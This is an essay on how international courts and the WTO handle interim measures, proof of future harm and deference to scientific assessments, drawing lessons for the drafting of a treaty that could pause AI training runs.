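ICC judges can detain a suspect long before they decide whether he is guilty, to keep him from fleeing or threatening witnesses. Courts that hear disputes between states can similarly order provisional measures, which bind the parties until the final decision. Judges often make these orders within weeks, after seeing only a fraction of the evidence. They therefore accept much weaker proof than they would for a final judgment, but they also require a good reason not to wait.

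### The ICJ's four conditions

Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute lets the Court order measures to preserve either side's rights if circumstances require it. The article doesn't specify those circumstances, so the judges have developed four conditions.

Before making an interim order, the Court must have jurisdiction prima facie, meaning that some treaty seems at first sight to give it power over the dispute. This test is easier to meet than the WTO's "prima facie case". In March 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide in Darfur through its support for a militia there. Because the Emirates had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation excluding the Court's jurisdiction, the judges refused in May to order anything and struck out the case, without considering how strong Sudan's evidence was.

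A court's preliminary view that it has jurisdiction can be wrong. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia did not comply. Two years later the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over the claim on which it had based the order.

Next, the rights the applicant wants to protect must be plausible, a condition that has caused more argument than the other three together. The measures requested must also be linked to those rights. Guinea-Bissau failed on this point in 1990. It had asked the Court to declare an arbitration award on its sea boundary with Senegal invalid, and meanwhile to stop both countries' activities in the disputed waters. The Court refused the measures because the case was about the award, while the measures would have protected rights in the sea.

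Finally, there must be a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning harm that could occur before the final judgment and that the judgment could not undo. In 1991 Finland tried to stop Denmark from building a bridge that would keep tall oil rigs from leaving the Baltic. The judges found no urgency because the bridge would not obstruct passage before the end of 1994, and they expected to decide the case by then.

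### How plausibility became a condition

For most of its history, the Court did not ask whether the applicant's rights were plausible. Judge Ronny Abraham proposed this test in 2006, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. According to The Critic, he wanted "some minimum review" of whether the rights existed, partly because the Court had by then made clear that its interim orders were binding. This is a good reason because a binding order restricts a state that may turn out to have done nothing wrong.

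The ICJ as a whole adopted the condition in *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2009), usually known as *Belgium v. Senegal*. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, who was accused of torture, and feared that Senegal would let him leave. The Court held that it should make an interim order only if the rights claimed were "at least plausible". Belgium's were, because they rested on a possible reading of the Convention against Torture. But Senegal had promised to keep Habré in the country, so the Court found no urgency and made no order.

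Judge Abdul Koroma objected two years later that the Court had never explained the new plausibility condition. Koroma (2011) pointed out that it first appeared in a passage about a separate requirement, the link between rights and measures. In the 2011 order that prompted his objection, the Court named plausibility alongside that link in a new heading, which he read as tacitly acknowledging the condition. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, calls the condition "an extremely low bar". American courts require more for a preliminary injunction, since the applicant must have a fair chance of winning the case.

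### Whether the right or the claim must be plausible

A right can be plausible even when there is little reason to think anyone has violated it. A homeowner has a right not to have her house burgled, but that doesn't make it plausible that her neighbour has burgled it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Court requires only a plausible right or also a plausible claim that the other state is violating it.

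Ukraine sued Russia in January 2017 under two treaties. Under the treaty against financing terrorism, it accused Russia of supplying armed groups in eastern Ukraine, and cited attacks such as the shooting down of Flight MH17. That treaty covers funds provided with the intention or knowledge that they will be used for terrorism, which includes killing civilians in order to intimidate a population. In April 2017 the Court refused measures on this claim because Ukraine had not supplied enough evidence to make it plausible that the required intention or knowledge and the purpose of intimidation were present. Under the treaty against racial discrimination, the Court ordered Russia to let the Crimean Tatars keep their representative institutions, including an assembly called the Mejlis, and to make education in Ukrainian available in Crimea.

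Myanmar's lawyers tried the same reasoning in 2020, arguing that The Gambia had to show a plausible case of genocidal intent and could not do so if the army's conduct had other explanations. The Court replied that the exceptional gravity of the charge did not require it to decide on genocidal intent at that stage. The gravity rule therefore has much less force before the final judgment. Völkerrechtsblog's *Reinventing an unfortunate invention* notes that this was the first genocide case in which the Court applied the plausibility condition. The judges considered the UN mission's description of the pattern of conduct against the Rohingya and found the rights The Gambia claimed plausible.

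The risk was easier to establish. The Irish Times' *Top UN court orders Myanmar to take urgent steps to protect Rohingya* reports that the Court considered the 600,000 Rohingya still in Myanmar "extremely vulnerable". The judges also thought Myanmar's own efforts insufficient. Only four months earlier, the UN mission had warned that the Rohingya there remained at serious risk of genocide.

South Africa sued Israel over Gaza on 29 December 2023. In its order of 26 January 2024, the Court described the deaths, the hunger and several statements by Israeli leaders, and then found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible. It ordered Israel to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts, to let in humanitarian aid and to preserve evidence. South Africa had also asked the Court to order Israel to stop its military campaign, but the Court did not do so.

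Many journalists and diplomats took this to mean that the Court had found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide. Joan Donoghue, the Court's president at the time, rejected this reading after she retired. In the BBC's *Former head of ICJ explains ruling on genocide case against Israel*, she said the Court had decided that the Palestinians had a "plausible right" to protection from genocide and that South Africa could bring the claim, but had not decided whether the claim of genocide was plausible. JNS's *Media wrong to report court ruled plausible claim of Israeli genocide* quotes her as saying that the test concerns "the plausibility of the rights".

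Donoghue described the wording of the order correctly, but in practice the judges seem to require at least some evidence connecting the facts to the right. If the condition concerned only the right, it would exclude hardly anyone in a genocide case, because the Convention protects every national, ethnic, racial and religious group. It would also be hard to explain why the court refused part of Ukraine's request in 2017, even though Russia plainly had a duty to co-operate against terrorist financing.

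Judge Georg Nolte's separate declaration in the Gaza case shows how little evidence an interim order may require. He was not persuaded that South Africa had plausibly shown genocidal intent behind Israel's military operation itself. He still voted for the order because he thought statements by some Israeli officials created a real risk to the Palestinians' rights under the Genocide Convention. A judge can support an interim order on genocide while doubting that a genocide is under way, so the order is weak evidence of who will win the case.

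### What an order costs if the claim is false

Decision theory can justify this low standard when complying with the order would do little harm. An innocent state loses almost nothing when a court orders it not to commit genocide, since the Convention already forbids it. If an unnecessary order does 1 unit of harm and a necessary one prevents 99 units more harm than it does, the order is justified if the probability that it is necessary exceeds 1 per cent. An order to stop fighting could harm an innocent state much more, so it requires a higher probability. The Court does not reason in these terms, but in January 2024 it ordered the prevention of genocide and declined to order an end to the fighting.

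The Court's 2022 order placed a heavy burden on Russia, but the Court also had more basis for it. Russia had justified its invasion partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide, and as Völkerrechtsblog points out, the judges had no evidence for that accusation.

In 2015, Côte d'Ivoire asked a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to make Ghana stop all oil drilling in waters that both countries claimed. The judges found the Ivorian rights plausible but forbade only new drilling. They reasoned that stopping existing drilling would cost Ghana and its contractors a great deal of money, and that abandoned equipment might deteriorate and pollute the sea. In 2017 the chamber drew a boundary largely in Ghana's favour and found that Ghana had not violated Côte d'Ivoire's rights, so a complete halt would have cost Ghana and its contractors that money needlessly.

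### Tuna, nuclear fuel and scientific uncertainty

ITLOS makes interim orders under Article 290 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows a court with prima facie jurisdiction to preserve the parties' rights or "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". Judges can therefore act to protect the sea even if the applicant's own rights are not at risk. If a case is going to arbitration but the parties have not yet appointed the arbitrators, ITLOS may make an order if the matter is too urgent to wait. Once appointed, the arbitrators can change, revoke or confirm the order.

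In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999), Australia and New Zealand asked ITLOS to stop a Japanese experimental fishing programme. The three countries had agreed on national catch limits, but Japan was exceeding its share and said the extra catch would produce data on whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand said the extra fishing endangered the stock. ITLOS admitted it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but held that the three countries should act "with prudence and caution". It ordered all of them to keep to the last agreed limits and to count any experimental catch towards them.

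Japan had said its programme for 1999 would end on 31 August, four days after the order, but had made no such promise about later years. The judges were therefore protecting the stock mainly from future fishing. In August 2000 the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order.

In *MOX Plant* (2001), Ireland wanted Britain to suspend its approval of a factory at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive discharges, accidents and attacks on ships carrying the material. It argued that, under the precautionary principle, Britain had to show that the plant would do no harm. Britain replied that the risk was negligible and that Ireland had not proved otherwise. It also promised that the plant would export no fuel before the summer of 2002.

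ITLOS found no urgent need to stop the plant in the short time before the arbitrators could take over. It ordered the two countries only to exchange information, monitor the risks to the Irish Sea and work out measures to prevent pollution. Ireland's argument about the burden of proof did not help its case because ITLOS could decide the request on urgency alone.

The scientific uncertainty differed between the two cases. In the tuna case, everyone accepted that the stock was severely depleted, but the scientists disagreed about its recovery and what to do. In the other, Britain and Ireland disagreed about whether there was any serious danger. Judges apparently need some agreed or well-supported danger before they will restrict an activity out of caution. The restriction on Japan was also modest, since it could still catch its full quota.

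### How quickly courts act, and for how long

The shortest wait for an interim order in the table is one day, in 1999, when Germany asked the ICJ to stop Walter LaGrand's execution in Arizona. The Court made the order on the day he was due to be executed, but Arizona executed him anyway. In 2001 the Court settled in the same case that such orders are binding.

| Case | Days from request to decision | What happened later |
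|---|---|---|
| *LaGrand* (1999) | 1 | The ICJ found in 2001 that the United States had breached the order |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2022) | 18 | The ICJ found in 2024 that it lacked jurisdiction over the claim behind the order |
| *MOX Plant* (2001) | 24 | Ireland withdrew the case |
| *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999) | 28 | Arbitrators revoked the order after about a year |
| *South Africa v. Israel* (2024) | 28 | The parties' written arguments are due to continue until 2029 |
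| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020) | 73 | The ICJ found genocide, seven years after the application |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2017) | 93 | The ICJ gave its final judgment in 2024 |

Interim orders can last for years. The ICJ normally sets no expiry date, so an order stays in force until the final judgment. Israel's last written submission is due on 22 May 2029, according to JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*. By then the January 2024 order against Israel will have been in force for more than five years, and the court will not yet have held hearings on the merits.

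The Court can change an order when circumstances change. In December 2023 it ordered Venezuela not to alter the situation in Essequibo, a region that Guyana governs and Venezuela claims. Venezuela then planned to hold elections there, so Guyana returned to the Court in March 2025. Within two months the Court ordered Venezuela not to hold them. The Court also strengthened its order for Gaza twice in 2024. But somebody usually has to ask for a change, and the state that obtained an order does not have to justify it periodically to keep it in force.

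### Myanmar's breach of the order to preserve evidence

The 2020 order in The Gambia's case required Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, to ensure that its armed forces did not commit them, and to preserve evidence. The duty to preserve evidence was unusual. In *UN court's emergency measures in Rohingya case*, the legal scholar Rose attributes it to The Gambia's persuasive evidence that Myanmar had already destroyed evidence. Myanmar also had to report on its compliance within four months, then every six months until the final judgment.

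Myanmar sent twelve reports, according to Eurasia Review's *Genocide Against The Rohingya*. In them it claimed to have complied, citing three presidential directives and its efforts to preserve evidence. For years the public could not check these claims. Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) says the reports became public only recently. Another article on Völkerrechtsblog explains an amendment to the Court's rules that now makes publication the norm unless a party objects and the Court agrees to keep a report confidential.

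The army had meanwhile destroyed evidence. *แฉหลักฐาน! เมียนมาเผาทำลาย 5 หมู่บ้านโรฮิงญา หลังศาลโลกสั่งห้ามทำลายหลักฐาน*, an article on the Thai news site The Thaiger, reports the Court's findings. In May 2020, less than four months after the order, soldiers burned a large area of Buthidaung township that contained the remains of at least five Rohingya villages. In 2021 Myanmar finished building at least one state base on the site of another village. The UN human rights office had checked witnesses' accounts of the burning against satellite images, and IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar, had tracked the construction.

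Myanmar denied the breach, relying partly on a 2020 directive that forbade officials to destroy possible evidence. The directive shows that the government knew of its duty, but not that the soldiers obeyed. The judges found a breach by eleven votes to four. Six judges had rejected the finding of genocide, so at least two of them must have accepted the finding of breach, which did not depend on a finding of genocide.

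The ICJ had reached a similar result in Ukraine's case in 2024. It held that Russia had violated the 2017 order by keeping its ban on the Mejlis in place, even though it did not find that the ban was racial discrimination.

The Gambia won less than it asked for on the interim order. According to The Thaiger, the judges found too little evidence that Myanmar had broken the other two duties after January 2020. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that The Gambia also sought restitution and compensation for breaches of the order, but the Court considered its declaration of a breach a sufficient remedy. The declaration came more than six years after the fire, too late for anyone to restore the sites. A party with something to hide might well prefer such a declaration to the findings investigators would have made.

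### A temporary measure for AI

A treaty body that wanted to pause an AI training run before making a trigger finding would have to copy four of these safeguards. First, it should show that the pause is urgent because the developer could finish the run or release the model before the body could examine the evidence. Second, it should show that the feared harm is irreversible. The theft or publication of a model would usually qualify, because nobody can reliably recall every copy, while a developer's financial loss is easier to compensate. Third, the pause should have a limited duration, perhaps 30 days, since an ICJ-style order could outlast the model's commercial life. Fourth, the developer should be able to ask for a review at any time, for example after new tests or an offer to continue under supervision. Plausible evidence of danger may be enough for a short pause on these terms, but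 the body should secure copies of the model and its test logs on the first day, because a later finding against the developer could not restore them if they had been destroyed.

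## Proving harm that has not yet happened

A court making an interim order has to predict only what might happen before its final judgment, but in disputes about pollution and dams, judges have had to rule on harm that might appear decades later or never. They have demanded strong proof from a state that wants to stop its neighbour's activity or escape its own treaty obligations, but much less proof before requiring a state to study a danger or guard against it.

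### Past damage and future fumes in *Trail Smelter*

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. According to InforMEA, an online collection of environmental law, the arbitrators awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage done between 1932 and 1937, and dealt with future damage in a second decision three years later.

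In the *Trail smelter case* (1941), the arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to injure another by fumes if the case is serious and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. They required Canada to make sure that the smelter caused no more damage. Further damage was fairly easy to predict, because the smelter had already harmed farms in the valley and would go on releasing the same gas.

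The arbitrators also made rules for running the smelter. It had to cut its emissions if the wind was unfavourable and a recorder in the valley measured at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season. In bad air conditions it had to shut down. It could resume once the reading had stayed at 0.2 or below for an hour.

This was in effect a trigger clause, with a condition for ending the halt. The arbitrators had decided in advance which readings were dangerous, so nobody had to prove on a given day that the gas would kill a field of wheat. They could do this because they had years of measurements and records of damaged crops. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose their danger level without a comparable history of disasters.

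### What "imminent" meant in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended work in 1989, amid growing public opposition, and gave notice in 1992 to end the treaty. It claimed a "state of ecological necessity". Necessity is a narrow defence in international law. It lets a state break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

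Hungary feared that the Nagymaros dam would damage the riverside wells that supplied Budapest, and that the reservoir upstream would pollute the groundwater. In the ICJ's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the judges accepted that environmental danger could in principle justify breaking a treaty, but rejected Hungary's defence.

The judges explained that a peril is a risk, so Hungary did not have to show that any well was already polluted. But fearing a possible peril was not enough. Imminence meant "immediacy" or "proximity", and went far beyond possibility. The judges added that a distant peril can also be imminent if it is established to be no less certain and inevitable for being far off. By this test, an asteroid that astronomers know will hit the Earth in 2090 is an imminent peril today, while a dam with a 30 per cent chance of bursting tonight may not be.

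Hungary's main difficulty was that the harm was uncertain. The ICJ found that the danger to the water around Gabčíkovo was long-term and, more importantly, still unproven in 1989, when Hungary stopped work. It also thought Hungary could have protected Budapest in other ways, such as by adding gravel to the riverbed or treating the river water.

Such a strict test is reasonable for a state that wants to escape a promise, since treaties would be worth little if any worrying forecast could excuse a breach. It is a poor test for a halt that an AI treaty provides for, because ordering that halt breaks no promise. The test would better suit the use of force. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows force against someone who "imminently intends" to develop superintelligence, but does not define "imminently".

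A definition of "imminent" would matter, because the ICJ uses the word in two ways. For an interim order, harm is imminent if it could occur before the final judgment. For Hungary's defence, the harm had to be close to certain. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster next month, the danger could well be imminent in the first sense but not in the second.

### Pollution data in *Pulp Mills*

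Argentina sued Uruguay over a pulp mill on the Uruguayan bank of the river that forms their border. The mill opened in November 2007, while the case was under way. Argentina argued that the two countries' 1975 treaty on the river took a precautionary approach, and that Uruguay therefore had to prove the mill harmless. Uruguay replied that only explicit wording could reverse the burden of proof.

In the *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the ICJ agreed with Uruguay that Argentina had to prove its claims, even though precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty. Uruguay still had to co-operate by providing evidence it held.

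By the time of the judgment, the mill had been running for more than two years, so Argentina could rely on measurements instead of predictions. It claimed that dissolved oxygen, which fish need, had fallen to an average of 3.8 milligrams per litre, below the required minimum of 5.6. The Court found that the 3.8 figure was for oxygen demand, a different quantity, and that Argentina's own reports gave acceptable levels of dissolved oxygen.

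Argentina also blamed the mill's phosphorus for an algal bloom on 4 February 2009. The river contained too much phosphorus, but the mill's share was insignificant compared with other sources. The Court was not satisfied that the mill had caused the bloom, and found no conclusive evidence that its discharges had harmed the river.

Both mistakes would be easy to make when testing AI. A biology quiz may measure something other than a model's ability to help a novice in a laboratory, just as a test of oxygen demand does not measure dissolved oxygen. And novices' success with a model is weak evidence that the model helped them unless there is a control group.

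Argentina did win part of its case, because Uruguay had failed to inform the river's joint commission properly before authorising the mill. That failure was a breach whether or not the mill polluted anything.

### Duties that begin with a risk

The ICJ considered similar duties in two disputes about the San Juan River, which runs near the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua was dredging the river without properly assessing the effects across the border, and Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica was building a road along the bank without any such assessment.

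The ICJ's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) requires a state to find out whether an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment poses a risk of significant cross-border harm before starting it. If there is such a risk, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment, a study of the likely effects. If the study confirms the risk, the state must notify its neighbour and consult it where needed to decide on preventive measures.

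The Court reached different results for the two countries under this test. Costa Rica mainly feared that Nicaragua's dredging would take water from another river, the Colorado, and damage a wetland. A Nicaraguan study in 2006 had found no significant effect on the Colorado's flow, and experts for both sides later agreed. The Court concluded that the planned dredging carried no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out an assessment.

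Costa Rica's road was nearly 160 kilometres long, and about 108 kilometres of it followed the river. The judges thought a project of this size in this place carried a risk, because eroded soil could wash into the water. According to the ICJ's press release on the judgment, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the road's effects but not its duty to avoid causing environmental harm.

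Neither country could prove that the other had caused significant harm. Nicaragua estimated that its dredging had diverted less than 2 per cent of the water entering the Colorado, and Costa Rica offered no higher figure. Costa Rica showed that the Colorado's flow had fallen significantly between January 2011 and October 2014, but low rainfall might have been responsible. Costa Rica's road contributed at most 2 per cent of the sediment in the San Juan. In *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, Dugard agreed with his colleagues that neither side had proved its claim about the other's actions.

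A weakness in the Court's reasoning on the dredging is that it relied partly on what experts concluded afterwards. A state's duty to assess a risk should depend on what it could have known beforehand. Otherwise a state that skips the assessment may escape blame because it was lucky.

An AI treaty could similarly require a developer to assess a planned training run because of its size or the abilities of earlier models, without proof that the new model would be dangerous. The treaty should also forbid the run from starting until the assessment is complete. When the ICJ found that Uruguay and Costa Rica had broken their duties, it only declared the breaches, and left Uruguay's mill running and Costa Rica's road in place.

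### Probability and severity in the climate opinions

In May 2024, ITLOS issued an advisory opinion on states' obligations to one another concerning climate change, at the request of a group of small island states. The ICJ issued one on the same subject in July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry considerable legal authority.

Due diligence is a duty to make a serious effort to prevent harm, using the means available. A state can meet it even if the harm occurs. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment* reports that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called the standard "stringent" because greenhouse gas emissions create high risks of serious and irreversible harm to the sea.

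In its opinion, the ICJ followed ITLOS in holding that whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends on the probability and severity of the harm combined. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do to prevent it. A 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 50 per cent chance of 20 deaths both amount to 10 expected deaths, so a state might have to take comparable care in each case. The Court gave no such formula, but its approach resembles how decision theory recommends setting the threshold for a trigger finding.

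A state also breaches its duty if it ignores plausible indications of a potential risk. It must actively look for the scientific information it needs to judge how probable and serious the harm is, although the Court expects less of states that lack the resources. The same rule would be useful for AI developers, and it would require the wealthiest to run the most demanding tests.

The ICJ relied mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, for the science. States on both sides agreed that its reports were the best available science. The IPCC labels its conclusions by how certain they are. For example, it calls human influence "very likely" the main driver of sea level rise since 1971, meaning a probability of at least 90 per cent.

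The IPCC's forecasts of warming depend on what people do. Its best estimate of warming by the end of the century ranges from 1.4°C if emissions are very low to 4.4°C if they are very high. A forecast about an AI model would also depend on human choices, such as who gets access to it and what tools they connect to it. But governments haven't agreed on whose forecasts about AI to trust, so a treaty body would often have to settle scientific disputes that the ICJ could avoid.

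### The causal link for reparation

A state that breaks its climate obligations is responsible for the breach even if nobody can trace any damage to it. A state seeking reparation must also meet the ICJ's causation test, which the United Nations text gives as "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury.

Some states argued that nobody could prove such a link for climate change, because so many countries emit greenhouse gases. Others wanted the Court to presume it. The Court rejected both positions and divided the question into two. The claimant must first show that climate change caused the event or trend, such as a heatwave, that led to its losses, which science can often establish. It must then show how far the damage can be attributed to a particular state or group of states, which depends on the facts of each case.

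If a person used an AI model to make a weapon, a victim seeking compensation from the developer would have difficulty proving that the model caused the harm, because the attacker might have managed without it or used several models from different companies. A body deciding whether to halt training doesn't need to settle causation, because no damage has occurred yet. The treaty should therefore leave that question to later claims for compensation.

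### Two ways to write a trigger

Suppose that a treaty's drafters are choosing between these two clauses:

- **Capability clause:** "Training shall stop if the system can guide people with no laboratory experience through the test task in Annex A in at least one attempt in ten."
- **Harm clause:** "Training shall stop if continuing it will produce a system that causes serious harm."

The capability clause concerns what the system can do now. To test this, inspectors need a copy of the system, a group of novices, a harmless task and rules for deciding who has succeeded. They may still get the answer wrong, but another team can repeat the test.

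To apply the harm clause, the finder has to predict what the finished system will be able to do, whether a malicious person will get hold of it, whether safeguards will stop that person, and whether the attack will succeed. Only the first prediction is mainly about the system. Evidence for the others would have to come from security audits, police or intelligence agencies, and past attacks. If the finder needed the certainty that the ICJ required of Hungary, the clause would almost never apply.

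In theory the two clauses could halt exactly the same training runs. Suppose a halt does 10 units of harm, a catastrophe does 1,000, and a system with the capability has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe that the halt would prevent. Halting is then worthwhile if the probability of the capability is above 10 per cent. That threshold is equivalent to a 1 per cent probability of catastrophe, because one in ten capable systems would cause one.

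The two clauses differ in who estimates that one in ten chance. The drafters of the capability clause estimate it once, before they know which developer will lose money, whereas the harm clause requires the finder to estimate it again for every system while the developer's lawyers dispute each step. The drafters' estimate may go out of date, but they can revise an annex every year. The capability clause is the better choice for a rule that may halt an expensive project.

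### Why a halt during training needs a forecast

A capability clause still requires some prediction, because a halt can prevent only what further training would have produced. If a half-trained system can already guide a novice through the task, stopping the run will not remove that ability, and the developer will still need security measures to protect the system's files. The reason to stop training as well is that the finished system would probably be more dangerous.

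If the system can't yet do the task, a finding is more obviously a forecast. Developers save copies of a system, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training. Suppose novices succeed in 1 per cent of attempts with the first checkpoint, 3 per cent with the second and 6 per cent with the third. The finished system may well pass 10 per cent, but progress could also level off. Checkpoints make forecasting easier than it would be before training, but the forecast is still far from certain.

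Drafters can build the forecast into the clause by setting the trigger at 5 per cent instead of 10. The run would then halt at the third checkpoint, and the finder would need to establish only what that checkpoint can do. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends this buffer, and the *Trail Smelter* arbitrators did something similar when they chose a gas reading at which the smelter had to act. Drafters should base the lower figure on how much earlier systems improved between checkpoints.

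Without a buffer, the finder has to forecast the harm herself, and the treaty should set a separate standard for that forecast. English family courts already apply different standards to past facts and future harm. A treaty body could likewise require solid proof of the test results but accept a fairly modest probability that the finished system will be dangerous.

### Capability without danger

The main objection to a capability clause is that it can halt training when there is no real danger. An objector might compare this to arresting everyone strong enough to strangle someone. A system might be able to help make a pathogen but run only inside a secure laboratory, where a few vetted scientists use it to develop vaccines. Or older systems with the same ability might already be free to download, so stopping the new one would protect nobody.

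Fire regulations are a closer comparison. They limit how much petrol a shop may store without requiring proof that the shopkeeper is careless. Such a rule will sometimes burden a careful shopkeeper, but it spares inspectors from predicting who will start a fire. It is justified if petrol is dangerous enough in enough shops. The objection does show that the drafters should choose capabilities that are dangerous in most hands, and should weigh the loss from halting harmless projects when they set the trigger.

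Drafters could also write narrow exceptions. A developer might be allowed to continue training if it proved that freely available systems already give novices as much help with the same task, much as the judges compared the mill's phosphorus with what was already in the river. An exception for secure laboratories is riskier because it depends on a forecast that nobody will steal the system. If drafters allow it, the developer should have to prove that its security is good enough, and the exception should end if that security fails.

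A capability clause covers only the abilities its drafters listed, so it can also miss dangers they did not foresee. A harm clause could fill this gap if it allowed only a short pause, long enough for inspectors to design a test for the new ability and for the drafters to decide whether to add it to the annex.

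## How far judges defer to scientific assessments

Even if the clause is well drafted, somebody will appeal against the finding, and the people who hear the appeal will probably know less about the science than the people who made the finding. The treaty therefore needs a standard of review. When a student appeals against an exam mark, the school can have a second teacher mark the essay afresh, or it can check only that the first teacher followed the marking scheme and added up correctly. Lawyers call a fresh decision *de novo* review. The alternative is deference, which in its extreme form means accepting the expert's conclusion as long as she followed the right procedure.

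Judges who decide the science afresh may replace a good assessment with an amateur one. But if they accept every assessment, the appeal is pointless, and a government could block foreign beef to protect its farmers as long as it found one scientist who would say the beef was dangerous.

### The hormone ban in 1998

In *EC – Hormones*, the European Communities wanted the panel to defer to their view that growth hormones made beef unsafe. They relied on a WTO rule about dumping, the sale of exports at unfairly low prices. That rule requires a panel to accept a national authority's unbiased and objective evaluation of the facts, even if the panel might have reached a different conclusion. The WTO Appellate Body refused to apply the rule because governments had not included it in the SPS Agreement. Instead, it told panels to make an "objective assessment of the facts", which meant neither *de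 novo* review nor "total deference".

This excludes the extremes but gives a panel little guidance on how much to defer between them. The Appellate Body gave more guidance on minority opinion. It said that responsible governments usually follow mainstream science but may also act in good faith on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected scientists, especially if the danger is life-threatening and imminent. Governments don't have to show that a risk exceeds some minimum size. They may also consider how farmers might misuse the hormones, because the relevant risk is the one that exists outside the laboratory.

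The Europeans still lost. The studies that examined these hormones as growth promoters found them safe, mostly on the assumption that farmers used them properly. Other studies linked hormones to cancer in general but did not deal with residues in meat. Dr Lucier, one of the panel's experts, estimated that one in a million women would get breast cancer from eating meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body thought this single opinion could not outweigh the studies, since it was not based on his own research into such residues.

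In the WTO dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body said that up to 371 people in the European Union might get cancer if one scientist's estimate was right. His estimate covered only women, so the figure should have been about half that. The panel had made a worse mistake by attributing the risk to all the oestrogen in the meat instead of the small amount that farmers added. The Appellate Body noticed the panel's mistake but did not overturn the findings because of it, since it intervenes over a panel's handling of evidence only when an error is serious enough to cast doubt on the panel's good faith. A government that loses on the facts at the WTO therefore has little chance of reopening them on appeal. AI developers would have the same difficulty if a treaty had two levels of appeal and the first misread their test results.

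### The checks of 2008

After losing, the Europeans commissioned 17 studies, and in 2003 they adopted a new directive that banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanently and five others provisionally. The United States and Canada kept their retaliatory sanctions, so the Europeans filed a complaint of their own.

In *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO Appellate Body explained that a panel should decide whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence support a risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct. The panel first identifies the science behind the restriction and then makes three checks.

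Judges can check whether the science comes from a respected and qualified source. This covers methods as well as credentials. Other scientists in the field must be able to recognise the work as legitimate, even if most of them think it is wrong. A careful experiment by an unknown team might pass, but a hunch would fail even if it came from a famous chemist. The check is easier to apply in toxicology, which has agreed methods, than in a field where researchers still argue about how to run a test.

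The panel also asks whether the assessor's reasoning is objective and coherent. Suppose a surveyor finds damp in one corner of a cellar and concludes that the owner must demolish the house. A judge can see, without measuring the damp, that the finding alone doesn't support the conclusion. But she may not know how fast damp spreads, so panels may ask experts whether the evidence supports the assessor's conclusions, though they should not ask whether the experts would have reached the same ones.

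Finally, the results must "sufficiently warrant" the restriction. The Europeans failed this test in 1998 because studies that find a substance safe do not support banning it. Governments may choose how much risk to accept, and the Europeans said they would accept no avoidable risk. But the WTO Appellate Body pointed out that this choice must not make the assessment less rigorous or determine its result.

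The panel in the 2008 case had compared its experts' opinions and sided with the majority, or with whoever had argued best, so the Appellate Body reversed its findings on the ban. When competent scientists disagree, deferential review leaves the decision to whoever made the first assessment, so the two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose seven competent toxicologists think a hormone is safe and three think it is dangerous. A panel looking for the better view would probably strike down a ban. A panel applying the three checks might uphold it, and might also uphold another government's decision to follow the seven and allow the hormone.

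The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Administrative Law Tools and the Mood of the Appellate Body Decision* (2008) compares the Appellate Body's ruling to American courts' review of government agencies. It cites Justice Felix Frankfurter's remark that a court should treat the required "mood" as a standard for judgement and not a set of rigid rules. *Of Apples and Oranges and Hormones in Beef*, a law journal article, objects that the Appellate Body has never given a strong justification for its standard of review. This criticism is fair, because in 1998 the Appellate Body relied mainly on the balance of powers that governments had negotiated.

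A better justification for deference is that a government, unlike a trade panel, answers to the people who would be harmed if it got the science wrong. But this supports deferring only to a government protecting its own population, not to an AI developer judging a risk to everyone else.

### Closer scrutiny in *Australia – Apples*

Australia had kept out New Zealand's apples for about ninety years, largely because it feared fire blight, the disease at issue in the Japanese case described earlier. In 2006 its officials finished a risk analysis that would let the apples in under strict conditions. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the panel found that the risk analysis and all sixteen quarantine measures New Zealand had challenged broke the SPS Agreement.

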